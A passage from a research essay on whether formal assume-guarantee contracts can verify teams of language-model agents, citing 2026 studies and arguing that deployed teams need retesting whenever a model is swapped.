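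These experiments do not rule out a contract. As shown earlier, the complete behaviour of the other components in a closed model is always a sufficient assumption for proving a trace property. Whether a finished program catches 95% of a fixed set of patients is a property of a single run, so the result applies to a complete model of the sepsis team. But the assumption might amount to a full copy of the other eight agents, which nobody could read.

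An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) rules out one narrow kind of contract, which limits only how often each agent makes each choice. Nine agents each chose which service to use, guided by a number in their instructions. In some groups all nine had the same number, and in others the numbers differed. The researchers used the same collection of numbers and prompts in both conditions and changed only how they grouped them. Two of the models tested chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups with different numbers made much better use of the services. A contract that limits only these rates cannot distinguish the groups, so it cannot guarantee the better result, though one that also requires the agents' numbers to differ might.

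Nobody has shown that contracts for diligence must fail in the same way. Some learned agents already have local contracts. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter restricts each agent's actions so that it meets its own obligations, and each agent relies on the others to meet theirs. This works because the obligations are formulas about observable events. "Runs the complete program on real data before delivery" is close to such a formula, but "takes responsibility for the whole" is not yet one.

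For language-model agents in general, the evidence supports only the claim that nobody has found suitable contracts. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose probabilistic contracts for a single agent and call the extension to several agents "the most important unfinished business" in the field. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that well-engineered multi-agent systems currently rely on fixed procedures and testing instead of formal verification.

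Until that changes, developers have to test the team they intend to deploy, and test it again when they replace the model. In the sepsis task, switching a team from Sonnet 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have widened the gap from about 1 point to 59, and a company would not have discovered this by testing the new model alone.
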